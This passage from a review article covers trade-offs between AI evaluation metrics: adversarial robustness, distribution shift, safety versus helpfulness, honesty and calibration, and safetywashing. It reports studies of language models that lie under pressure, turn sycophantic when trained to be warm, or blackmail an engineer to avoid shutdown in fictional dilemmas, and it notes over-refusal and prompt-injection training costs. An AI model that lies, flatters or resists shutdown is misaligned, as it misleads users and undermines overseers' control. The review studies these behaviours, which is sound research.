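Measured accuracy under attack is also only an upper limit, since someone may find a better attack. One leaderboard entry dropped from 71.3% to 64.2% when researchers designed an attack for it. Another, published as a defence, has 93.8% clean accuracy but 0.3% under AutoAttack. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack found lower accuracy than almost all the original evaluations. A method that seems to gain robustness without losing clean accuracy may not have been tested against a strong enough attack.

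*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture. The robust models lost a mean of 7.9 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and more on the two harder datasets, with losses of 8.5 points on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, while the median ordinary model in the matched comparison had 83.1%.

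The mean losses cover only 81 of the 166 robust models in these three comparisons, those for which Bunzel found an exact match. For another 83, Bunzel used a related architecture, which seems to have caused an error on CIFAR-100. The implied ordinary accuracy for the most robust CIFAR-100 model is 95.3%, but Bunzel gives that same figure for the related architecture on CIFAR-10. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary WRN-28-10, which reaches 80.8% on CIFAR-100. The top CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench has 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% under attack, despite using a larger network and 50 million synthetic images.

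### Full fine-tuning and training only the last layer

Inputs can also differ from the training data without any attacker, as when a classifier trained on satellite images of North America is used on images of Africa. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of adapting a pretrained image network to a new task. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Linear probing updates only the last layer, which turns the network's features (the numbers it computes from an image) into a prediction. The third method is linear probing followed by full fine-tuning.

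They tested each method on familiar data, from the same source as the training images, and on ten sets of shifted data:

| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On average, full fine-tuning is more accurate than last-layer training on familiar data but less accurate on shifted data. This reversal appears on seven of the ten shifted sets. Full fine-tuning wins on both kinds of data for CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which researchers built to closely resemble the original test sets. Last-layer training wins on both for DomainNet, where the networks trained on sketches and then classified photographs, clip art and paintings, and it leads by 24 points on the shifted images. Without DomainNet, its average lead on shifted data falls from 6.9 points to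 5.0.

A toy example shows why full fine-tuning can do worse. Suppose the right output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the pretrained network computes a single feature, x₁ + x₂. The last layer multiplies this feature by a number v, which starts at zero. In all the training data, x₂ is zero.

Last-layer training raises v to 2, which gives the right output for every input. Full fine-tuning also changes the feature, and with very small training steps it ends with v = 1.25 and the feature 1.6x₁ + x₂, so the output is 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. This output is correct on the training data but wrong whenever x₂ isn't zero. Training adjusted v to fit the new weight on x₁ but left the feature's weight on x₂ unchanged, because the training data contained no information about that weight.

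Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They prove that, in simple linear networks with good enough pretrained features, full fine-tuning does worse on shifted data at every point in training, so stopping early can't fix the problem. Full fine-tuning also did worse in their experiments, averaging 61.3% on shifted data against 67.1% for last-layer training, even when they used the shifted data to choose when to stop. Full fine-tuning still has an advantage on familiar data when the pretrained features are imperfect, because it can adjust them to the task.

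The two-step method starts full fine-tuning from a last layer that already works. In the example, v is already 2, so there is no error to correct and the feature stays intact. On a set of animal photographs, the two-step method moved the features less than a fifteenth as far as full fine-tuning did. The theory also predicts that full fine-tuning moves the features of familiar images more than those of shifted ones. The features of familiar images did move more, but only by about 13%, which is weaker support for that part of the explanation.

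On average, the two-step method Pareto-dominates both others, and it needs about as much computation as full fine-tuning. The exception is satellite images, where it scored lower than full fine-tuning on familiar data (51.8% vs. 56.5%) but higher on shifted data (36.8% vs. 32.0%). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features may have been poor for that task.

### When familiar and shifted accuracy rise together

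A year earlier, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) had found in *Accuracy on the Line* that the two accuracies usually rise together. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After they rescaled both axes, the points often fell close to a straight line. The table gives R² for some of the fits.

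| Familiar data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

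On CIFAR-10, changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data shifted its accuracy on familiar data and its accuracy on shifted data together, along a single line. Where this holds, improving one accuracy also improves the other, so the two metrics rarely disagree about which method is better. But even when the line closely fits such different models, two methods that are only a point apart on familiar data can rank in the opposite order on shifted data.

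Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of the pattern. If the shift moves the data in a random direction unrelated to the classifiers, and the inputs have many dimensions, it affects all linear classifiers in nearly the same way. The argument doesn't apply to an adversary who knows the classifier and chooses the direction deliberately. This is why accuracy on familiar and shifted photographs can rise together, while adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy as it increases resistance to attack. Pretraining can also break the pattern, since the pretraining data may contain information about the shift. Last-layer training preserves what the network learned from those data, which fits Kumar and colleagues' results.

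The pattern extends to text. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) notes that language models that do better on familiar data are likely to do better on unfamiliar data. It removes this effect statistically before testing whether gains on one unfamiliar test carry over to another.

### When they move apart

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images reduced R² to 0.44, though it rose to 0.93 when the noise varied across pixels the way real images do. Camelyon17, where a model has to spot tumours in tissue slides from a hospital it hasn't seen, showed no clear linear relationship. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on the new one.

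Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked at Camelyon17 more closely. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks for one to ten passes through the data, with ten random seeds. For nearly every network, more passes raised accuracy on familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. Accuracy on familiar hospitals varied little, so they also trained sets of classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other. These classifiers covered a wider range and showed the decline more clearly. As accuracy on familiar hospitals increased, accuracy on the new one first rose, then fell.

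Earlier studies could easily have missed this decline. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together, keeping only the models trained for ten passes. The points formed a vertical line because the models had almost the same accuracy on familiar hospitals but widely varying accuracy on the new one. Some of the contrast in the full results comes from classifiers that the penalty pushed towards unusual solutions, and few developers would train such classifiers. But they also found inverse patterns on four of five other datasets using well-known training methods.

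Accuracy on familiar data can be negatively correlated with accuracy on shifted data when a feature predicts the label in the familiar data but misleads in the shifted data. One example is a background that usually appears with one kind of bird. The more a model relies on the background, the better it does on familiar images and the worse it does on shifted ones. According to *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024), wrong labels in the training data, combined with many features irrelevant to the task, can also be enough to make the correlation negative.

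These exceptions affect comparisons of training methods because researchers often use accuracy on familiar data to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. When accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data move in opposite directions, researchers who do this discard the models that do best on shifted data before comparing the methods.

### Other properties in face classifiers

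Robustness can also conflict with properties other than accuracy. In *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI*, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers to predict gender on four sets of face images. They changed the training to improve one property at a time and measured the effect on the others.

| Training change | Improved | Worsened |
| --- | --- | --- |
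| Differential privacy | Privacy | Explainability, fairness, accuracy |
| Fairness-focused training | Fairness, in the most biased models only | Otherwise fairness, explainability, robustness |
| Local gradient alignment | Explainability, robustness | Fairness, privacy, accuracy |
| Data augmentation | Robustness, explainability, accuracy | Privacy and fairness, slightly |

Differential privacy adds noise during training so that nobody can identify individuals' data from the model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that this cut accuracy by up to 33 percentage points in some configurations. Data augmentation, which trains the model on more varied versions of the training images, had the fewest side effects. No method improved fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness together.

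Local gradient alignment and data augmentation both made the classifiers more robust, but only local gradient alignment reduced accuracy. On these datasets, the drop in accuracy therefore came from the method used rather than from robustness itself. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews research on five such properties and describes possible conflicts between every pair. Cresswell was looking for conflicts, so the review can't show how common they are.

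### Language models

*PIPETTE* (2026) measured how much robustness training reduces a tool-using language model's performance on ordinary tasks. It trained Qwen3-4B to resist prompt injection, using two datasets and two methods, then counted how many of 97 such tasks the model completed.

| Training | First dataset | Second dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 of 97 (61.9%) | 60 of 97 (61.9%) |
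| Reinforcement learning | 53 (54.6%) | 59 (60.8%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48 (49.5%) | 52 (53.6%) |

The model completed fewer of the 97 tasks after each of the four training runs than before training, and reinforcement learning preserved more of its ability than supervised fine-tuning on both datasets. But the test is so small that even the largest drop, 12 tasks, is slightly under two standard errors if the results are treated as independent, and a drop of one task is no evidence of lost ability. Supervised fine-tuning may have done more damage because its examples were not the model's own responses.

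A better objective can reduce this loss of ordinary performance in language models too. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) modified existing adversarial training methods to give more weight to the examples the model handled worst. In one group of tests, the most successful combination improved robustness and raised the average score on ordinary abilities from 80.7% to 83.2%. That average includes responses to harmless requests, so it should fall if a model starts refusing too much. The starting model had already had adversarial training, so the gain may only recover part of the ability lost in that training.

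## Experiments on helpfulness, honesty and refusal

Developers want an assistant to be helpful, tell the truth and refuse harmful requests. They usually train for all three at once.

### Post-training methods on the same data

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, started from a LLaMA-7B model that had already had supervised fine-tuning on general instructions. They trained copies of it further on the same mix of general and safety preference data, using four methods:

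- PPO is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.
- DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model.
- KTO doesn't need pairs, only a label marking each response as good or bad.
- ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response with a term that raises its odds over the rejected one. It has no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

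A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, then judged the responses. Factuality is the share of responses it rated at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer. These are the results on prompts from outside the training datasets:

| Method | Factuality, general instructions | Factuality, multi-step instructions | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | Harmful answers, DataAdvisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
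| Starting model | 60.5% | 75.8% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| PPO | 58.9% | 75.4% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 66.2% | 85.0% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| KTO | 66.9% | 85.8% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 62.1% | 81.1% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

The clearest reversal is between KTO and PPO. KTO is better on factuality and PPO is better on safety, by more than three standard errors in every column. ORPO is also better than PPO on factuality and much worse on safety, but its factuality lead is clear only on the multi-step instructions.

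DPO comes close to matching or beating the other three methods in every column. KTO leads it in factuality by less than a point, which is noise, and DPO gives far fewer harmful answers than KTO. DPO also beats PPO in three columns and roughly ties in the fourth. Its main drawback is the length of its answers. The judge rated 26% of DPO's answers to general instructions at least as concise as the reference, compared with 56% of PPO's.

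The factuality results are less reliable than the safety results. The judge's labels matched those of human annotators 98% of the time on harmful answers but only 78% of the time on factuality. Factuality also includes completeness, and models trained with DPO and KTO tend to write longer answers, so some of their lead may come from length.

The safety ranking also changed with the starting model. On Qwen2, KTO gave harmful answers to about 16% of harmful requests and DPO to 42%, the reverse of their order on LLaMA. ORPO was the least safe of the preference methods on both models. Janiak and colleagues didn't run PPO on Qwen2.

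### Training models to be warm

Preference data mix many qualities, so it is hard to tell which one caused a change. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried to change only warmth. They had GPT-4o rewrite the responses in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

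The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. Error rates rose by 4.9 points on trivia, 5.4 on disinformation, 8.4 on common falsehoods and 8.6 on medicine. The average rise was 7.4 points. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which must describe particular models or conditions.)

Warm models had higher error rates than the originals, and the gap depended on what else the user said. It was 11 percentage points when the user added a wrong belief, such as that the capital of France is London. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model.

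To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the extra errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Measures of warmth and accuracy therefore disagree about which training set is better. The two styles may differ in more than warmth, but adjusting for response length only reduced the average gap in error rates between warm and original models from 7.4 points to 7.0.

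A developer who ran only standard tests would have missed most of this and seen little reason not to release the warm version. Warm models scored about the same as the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K's maths problems, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

Commercial developers may use more elaborate training than this, and messages that combine sadness with a factual question may be rare. But the problem has also occurred in a deployed model. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it agreed with users too much.

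### Separating lies from mistakes

When a warm model tells a sad user that the Earth is flat, it may have lost the knowledge that the Earth is round, or it may be avoiding disagreement with the user. The stable MMLU scores suggest that it is avoiding disagreement, but they don't establish this for any particular answer. Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark distinguishes the two explanations for each question.

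Each of its 1,500 items has a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to say something false. The researchers also ask about the same fact three times without pressure, and add two related questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers given without pressure conflict, they record the model as having no belief about the fact, so nothing it says under pressure can count as a lie.

A language model extracts a definite claim from each reply. Its labels led to the same verdict as hand labelling in 86% of 150 cases. In another check, the researchers took GPT-4o out of the role the pressure prompt had given it and asked whether its earlier statement was true. GPT-4o's answers matched the benchmark's verdict 84% of the time.

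The negative correlation between training compute and honesty arises partly because small models often have no consistent belief about a question, so their answers can't count as lies. When Ren and colleagues excluded those cases, the correlation weakened but stayed negative. It disappeared when they used a stricter measure, running each pressure prompt ten times and counting a single lie as failure.

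The Qwen2.5 family allows a cleaner comparison than models from different companies. The last column is calculated from the two before it, and leaves out evasions and missing beliefs:

| Model size | Accuracy | Honest | Lied | Lies as a share of honest answers and lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 21% | 16% | 15% | 49% |
| 3 billion | 47% | 31% | 34% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 52% | 29% | 39% | 57% |
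| 14 billion | 64% | 27% | 48% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 64% | 29% | 44% | 60% |
| 72 billion | 66% | 23% | 49% | 68% |

The smallest model lies least but also gives the fewest honest answers, so it ranks above the largest model on one honesty metric and below it on the other. The measure in the last column avoids much of this problem, and larger models still tend to do worse on it. They may simply be better at playing the role the prompt assigns them.

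Model size doesn't determine the outcome, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had both the highest accuracy of the models tested (82%) and the highest share of honest answers (48%). It lied on 27% of items, compared with 63% for the less accurate Grok 2. Ren and colleagues also raised honesty in two Llama 2 models. Adding an instruction to be honest raised it by 12.2 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.8 points in the 13-billion-parameter model. Light training that pushed the models' internal activations towards those produced by an honesty prompt raised it by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively.

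### The safety tax

Training a model for ability can weaken its refusals, and training it to refuse can reduce its ability. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed both effects in *Safety Tax*, using s1.1-32B, a model that other researchers had made by training a Qwen model on worked reasoning. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, using two datasets. SafeChain includes long reasoning before each response, while DirectRefusal pairs every request with the same short piece of reasoning and a refusal.

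| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal instead | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training raised accuracy by 23 points and more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. Safety training then lowered both. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain reduced accuracy less, though accuracy still fell on all three reasoning benchmarks. On MATH-500, the largest of the three, the drop was a little over two standard errors.

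Huang and colleagues suggest that the trade-off may be unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their results don't establish this. DirectRefusal also trains the model to think briefly and in a fixed form, which could harm its mathematics even if the requests were harmless. The choice of data clearly matters, because a DeepSeek model trained on SafeChain lost only one point on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. SafeChain's reasoning came from a related DeepSeek model, so the training text was probably more familiar to the model being trained. The safety gain was also smaller, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO32B, lost eight points on GPQA and became no safer.

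Later work tries to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety data gives a better trade-off. DirectRefusal's reasoning was identical every time as well as short, which may explain why its result seems to contradict this finding. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) starts with a warm-up on safety reasoning, then replaces imitation with several automatically checked rewards. It trains on examples of moderate difficulty.

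Latif, Dailey and colleagues' *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a safety repair with almost no measurable loss of capability. At each step, they made 30 slightly altered copies of VibeThinker-3B, scored the copies' responses to harmful and harmless prompts, and moved the weights towards the copies that did best. A second term pulled the weights back towards their starting values. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while accuracy on 200 maths problems went from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem.

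GRPO, which used different training data, left the unsafe rate at 15.2% and lowered maths accuracy to 88.0%. The repair did better than GRPO on both metrics. But each result comes from one training run, and the same Claude model supplied the rewards and judged the test. The repaired model may also refuse more harmless requests, which the maths score doesn't measure.

### When more truthful answers weaken refusals

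Two safety-relevant properties can also conflict. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct give false answers, then applied its effect in reverse to make the model more truthful. They varied the strength of the reversed effect and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests from two collections.

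| Strength of the push | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance, StrongReject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At the strongest setting, accuracy nearly doubled and the model complied with most harmful requests. Two existing methods that edit a model's internal activations to make it more truthful also increased compliance with harmful requests. But these interventions change a model as it runs, and ordinary training on true answers might not have the same effect.

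Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the conflict to attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. Some of the heads that contribute to false answers also contribute to refusals, so suppressing false answers weakens refusals too. When the researchers disabled 20 of these shared heads, compliance with harmful requests rose. Disabling any heads that support refusals should have this effect, so the result only partly supports their explanation.

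They propose a remedy that identifies the internal features associated with refusal and prevents fine-tuning from changing them. They report that this preserved refusals without harming performance on the training task. The remedy would make little sense if the two properties were inseparable. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also suggest some independence, since they became less truthful without refusing more.

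### Whether safety training lasts

Earlier studies of chatbots found that further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, could undo refusals. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) expected to see the same in agents, which act through tools instead of just answering. Plaut tested this on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky to carry out carelessly.

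In one task, the user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient but doesn't give the amount. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, scoring 3 out of 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose, scoring 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

Plaut used DPO to train four open models for safety, helpfulness, or one after the other. To measure how much of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training, the study compares three versions of each model:

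$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{safety}_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - \text{safety}_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{\text{safety}_{\text{safety only}} - \text{safety}_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

A value of 0 would mean that helpfulness training had erased the safety gain, and a value of 1 would mean that it had left the gain unchanged. The average was 0.84. Safety training, by contrast, erased almost all of the helpfulness gains, which had an average persistence of 0.11 or 0.04, depending on how far DPO allowed the model to move.

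This suggests that safety training is durable, but the trade-off between safety and helpfulness remained. Models that had safety training first stayed less helpful than models trained only for helpfulness. Across all the trained models, changes in safety and helpfulness fell close to a single downward line (R² = 0.77). Training on both scores together only produced another point on that line.

The scoring doesn't force this result, because an agent that looks up the missing information and then acts can get full marks for both helpfulness and safety. GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, compared with 2.25 and 1.39 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the training data included GPT-5.1's behaviour. DPO may be bad at teaching such strategies, or there may have been too few examples, since the combined training had much less data. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training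 was ineffective, which would make the safety gains look more durable than they are.

The developers of the OLMo 3 models released checkpoints from each stage of training, so researchers can track how the models change from one stage to the next. Latif and colleagues measured how often twelve of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. The two main training branches are Instruct, which produces an ordinary assistant, and Think, which produces a reasoning model.

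| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Both branches ended far safer than the base model, so full reasoning training doesn't necessarily make a model less safe. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages reversed only some of it. DPO, which came between the two stages in the table, raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and on AILuminate the final Instruct model gave unsafe answers twice as often as it had after supervised fine-tuning.

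The final Think model was less safe than the final Instruct model, by 3.7 and 5.6 points. The two branches used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning to reason. Some of the gap could also come from the model reasoning when it answers. Latif and colleagues switched thinking on and off in four Qwen3 models without changing their weights, and thinking raised the unsafe rate by 1.7 to 9.1 points. The smallest increase, in the 8-billion-parameter model, could be due to chance.

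### When two safety tests disagree

So far each safety score has stood for a broader property, such as a general tendency to refuse harmful requests, but training can also improve the score without improving the property. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where it might, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

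Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, misbehaviour fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. One safety metric improved and the other did not, so they don't rank the original and retrained models in opposite orders, but a developer would still draw different conclusions from them about whether the training had worked. The test had also become less useful for detecting the problem, because the model had practised on similar cases.

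A much smaller dataset, with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, matched the best result on the test and did better on an audit. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so it had no examples of the assistant itself resisting temptation. The quality of the advice was crucial, since misbehaviour on the test was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles.

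The same pattern appeared in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios.

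## Re-analyses: whether the disagreement is real or an effect of measurement

Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect score on the blackmail test was correct but easy to overinterpret. Comparisons between training methods can be misread in similar ways. The safety-relevant metric may depend partly on accuracy, so it changes whenever accuracy does. The models may differ in general capability for reasons unrelated to the method, such as size. The score may vary from run to run, or it may measure something other than what its name suggests. Any of these can make two metrics seem to disagree when they don't, or hide a real disagreement.

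### Calibration at equal accuracy

Suppose two models state 90% confidence in every answer. One is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is 0.10 and its Brier score is 0.17. The other is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is 0.30 and its Brier score is 0.33. The more accurate model looks much better calibrated, even though both express confidence in the same way. When confidence is a constant q and accuracy is a, ECE is |a − q|, so extra accuracy lowers ECE if the model is overconfident and raises it if the model is underconfident.

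Language models are usually overconfident, so higher accuracy usually lowers their expected calibration error (ECE). Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, measured this effect in 40 comparisons, using eight pairs of models on five sets of questions. Each pair was either a small and a large model from one family or a single model run with more and with less reasoning. The larger the stronger model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the weaker model's (correlation −0.67, 95% interval −0.81 to −0.45).

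They then compared calibration in three ways that control for accuracy:

- Keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Accuracy is then identical, and half of the comparisons kept at least 78% of the questions.
- Keep all the questions but reweight the stronger model's answers until its accuracy matches the weaker model's. To bring 80% down to 60%, each right answer counts as 0.75 of an answer and each wrong one as 2.
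- Pool the two models' answers to each question and have both models rate every answer in the pool.

These are the ECE figures for two of the pairs on 1,500 trivia questions, with confidence stated as a percentage:

| Model | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Same outcomes | Reweighted | Same answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 0.328 | 0.270 | 0.328 | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.7% | 0.206 | 0.276 | 0.400 | 0.186 |
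| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 0.299 | 0.183 | 0.299 | 0.236 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.1% | 0.189 | 0.183 | 0.295 | 0.188 |

Both large models have clearly better raw ECE than the smaller ones, but this lead disappears on questions with the same outcome. Reweighting makes the Llama models equal and puts the smaller Qwen model ahead. But when both models rate the same answers, the larger one is still better calibrated.

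Combining two metrics, three controls and three ways of measuring confidence turns the 40 comparisons into 720. Which model was better calibrated changed in 265 of them, or 37%. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions, 122 of these changes persisted in at least 95% of the resamples. Changes were more common when the accuracy gap between the two models exceeded ten points.

They call such a change a "ranking reversal", but the term doesn't mean that accuracy and calibration disagree. For the Qwen pair, the larger model leads on both metrics in the raw figures, and the metrics disagree only after reweighting.

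Some of these changes may come from the controls themselves. Suppose a strong model always states 80% and is right 80% of the time, while a weak one always states 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting lowers the strong model's accuracy to 60% but leaves its stated confidence at 80%, so its ECE rises to 0.20 while the weak model's stays at zero. If the strong model also gets right everything the weak one does, both models' accuracy on the questions with the same outcome is 75%, which gives the strong model an ECE of 0.05 and the weak one 0.15. Both controls therefore introduce calibration error, but reweighting favours the weak model and the same-outcome comparison favours the strong one. Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default, with the same-outcome comparison as a check on it.

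The raw figure is also still the right one for some purposes. A user who sees "90%" on answers that are right 60% of the time is badly misled, whatever the cause. Controlling for accuracy helps show whether a training method improved the model's confidence estimates or only its answers.

Accuracy can't explain a calibration gap between training methods that are about equally accurate. On HotpotQA, for example, RLCR and RLVR were within a point of each other in accuracy, but their calibration differed greatly. A finding is also more convincing when the change in accuracy should have moved the metric in the opposite direction. RLVR made a very overconfident model more accurate outside maths, which should have lowered its ECE, but its ECE rose. AUROC is another useful check because the proportion of right answers doesn't affect it.

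The Brier score needs even more care because it also depends on accuracy. The two perfectly calibrated models above have Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.24 only because their accuracy differs. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested chat models on MMLU and found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with a good Brier score, but only 0.20 with a good score on a root-mean-square version of ECE. They conclude that the Brier score is suitable for comparing calibration techniques on one model but misleading for comparing different models.

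That low correlation for an ECE-like measure seems to contradict Yang and colleagues. The source of the confidence scores may explain the contradiction. Ren and colleagues used the probabilities that models assigned to the answer options, which vary from question to question. Stated confidence is often close to 100% on every question, which makes ECE nearly equal to the error rate.

### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

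Ren and colleagues studied calibration as part of a wider survey of safety benchmarks. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, a weighted average of its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and maths. The weights came from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, after adjusting the safety benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

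| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving responses that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that get around refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.50 |
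| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, and about half the safety benchmarks correlated with capabilities about as strongly. A developer could therefore raise scores on those safety benchmarks just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

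Given these correlations, if one model is much more capable than another, it will probably also score better on ETHICS, so the agreement adds little information. It will probably do worse on sycophancy, but this disagreement may reflect its size rather than its training method.

A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may really repeat fewer falsehoods, which is good for their users. Such a benchmark can also detect changes that capability tests miss. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models, for example, repeated more falsehoods, though most kept their MMLU scores. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

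A reader raised another objection in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online summary of the paper by its authors. The more capable models may have been newer and had more safety training, which would produce a correlation without any direct link between capability and safety. Choosing different models could also change the result. For example, if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the WMDP correlation could turn positive. One of the authors accepted that the correlations depend on which models are included and aren't causal, but defended them as a starting point for finding the safety problems that will persist as models improve. The author thought the correlations made most sense among models trained with similar techniques.

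Some safety benchmarks correlate negatively with capability because of what they are meant to measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help with weapon design and GPT-2 can't. That disagreement between capability and safety is real, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5's developers used a worse training method.

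### Choosing which checkpoints to compare

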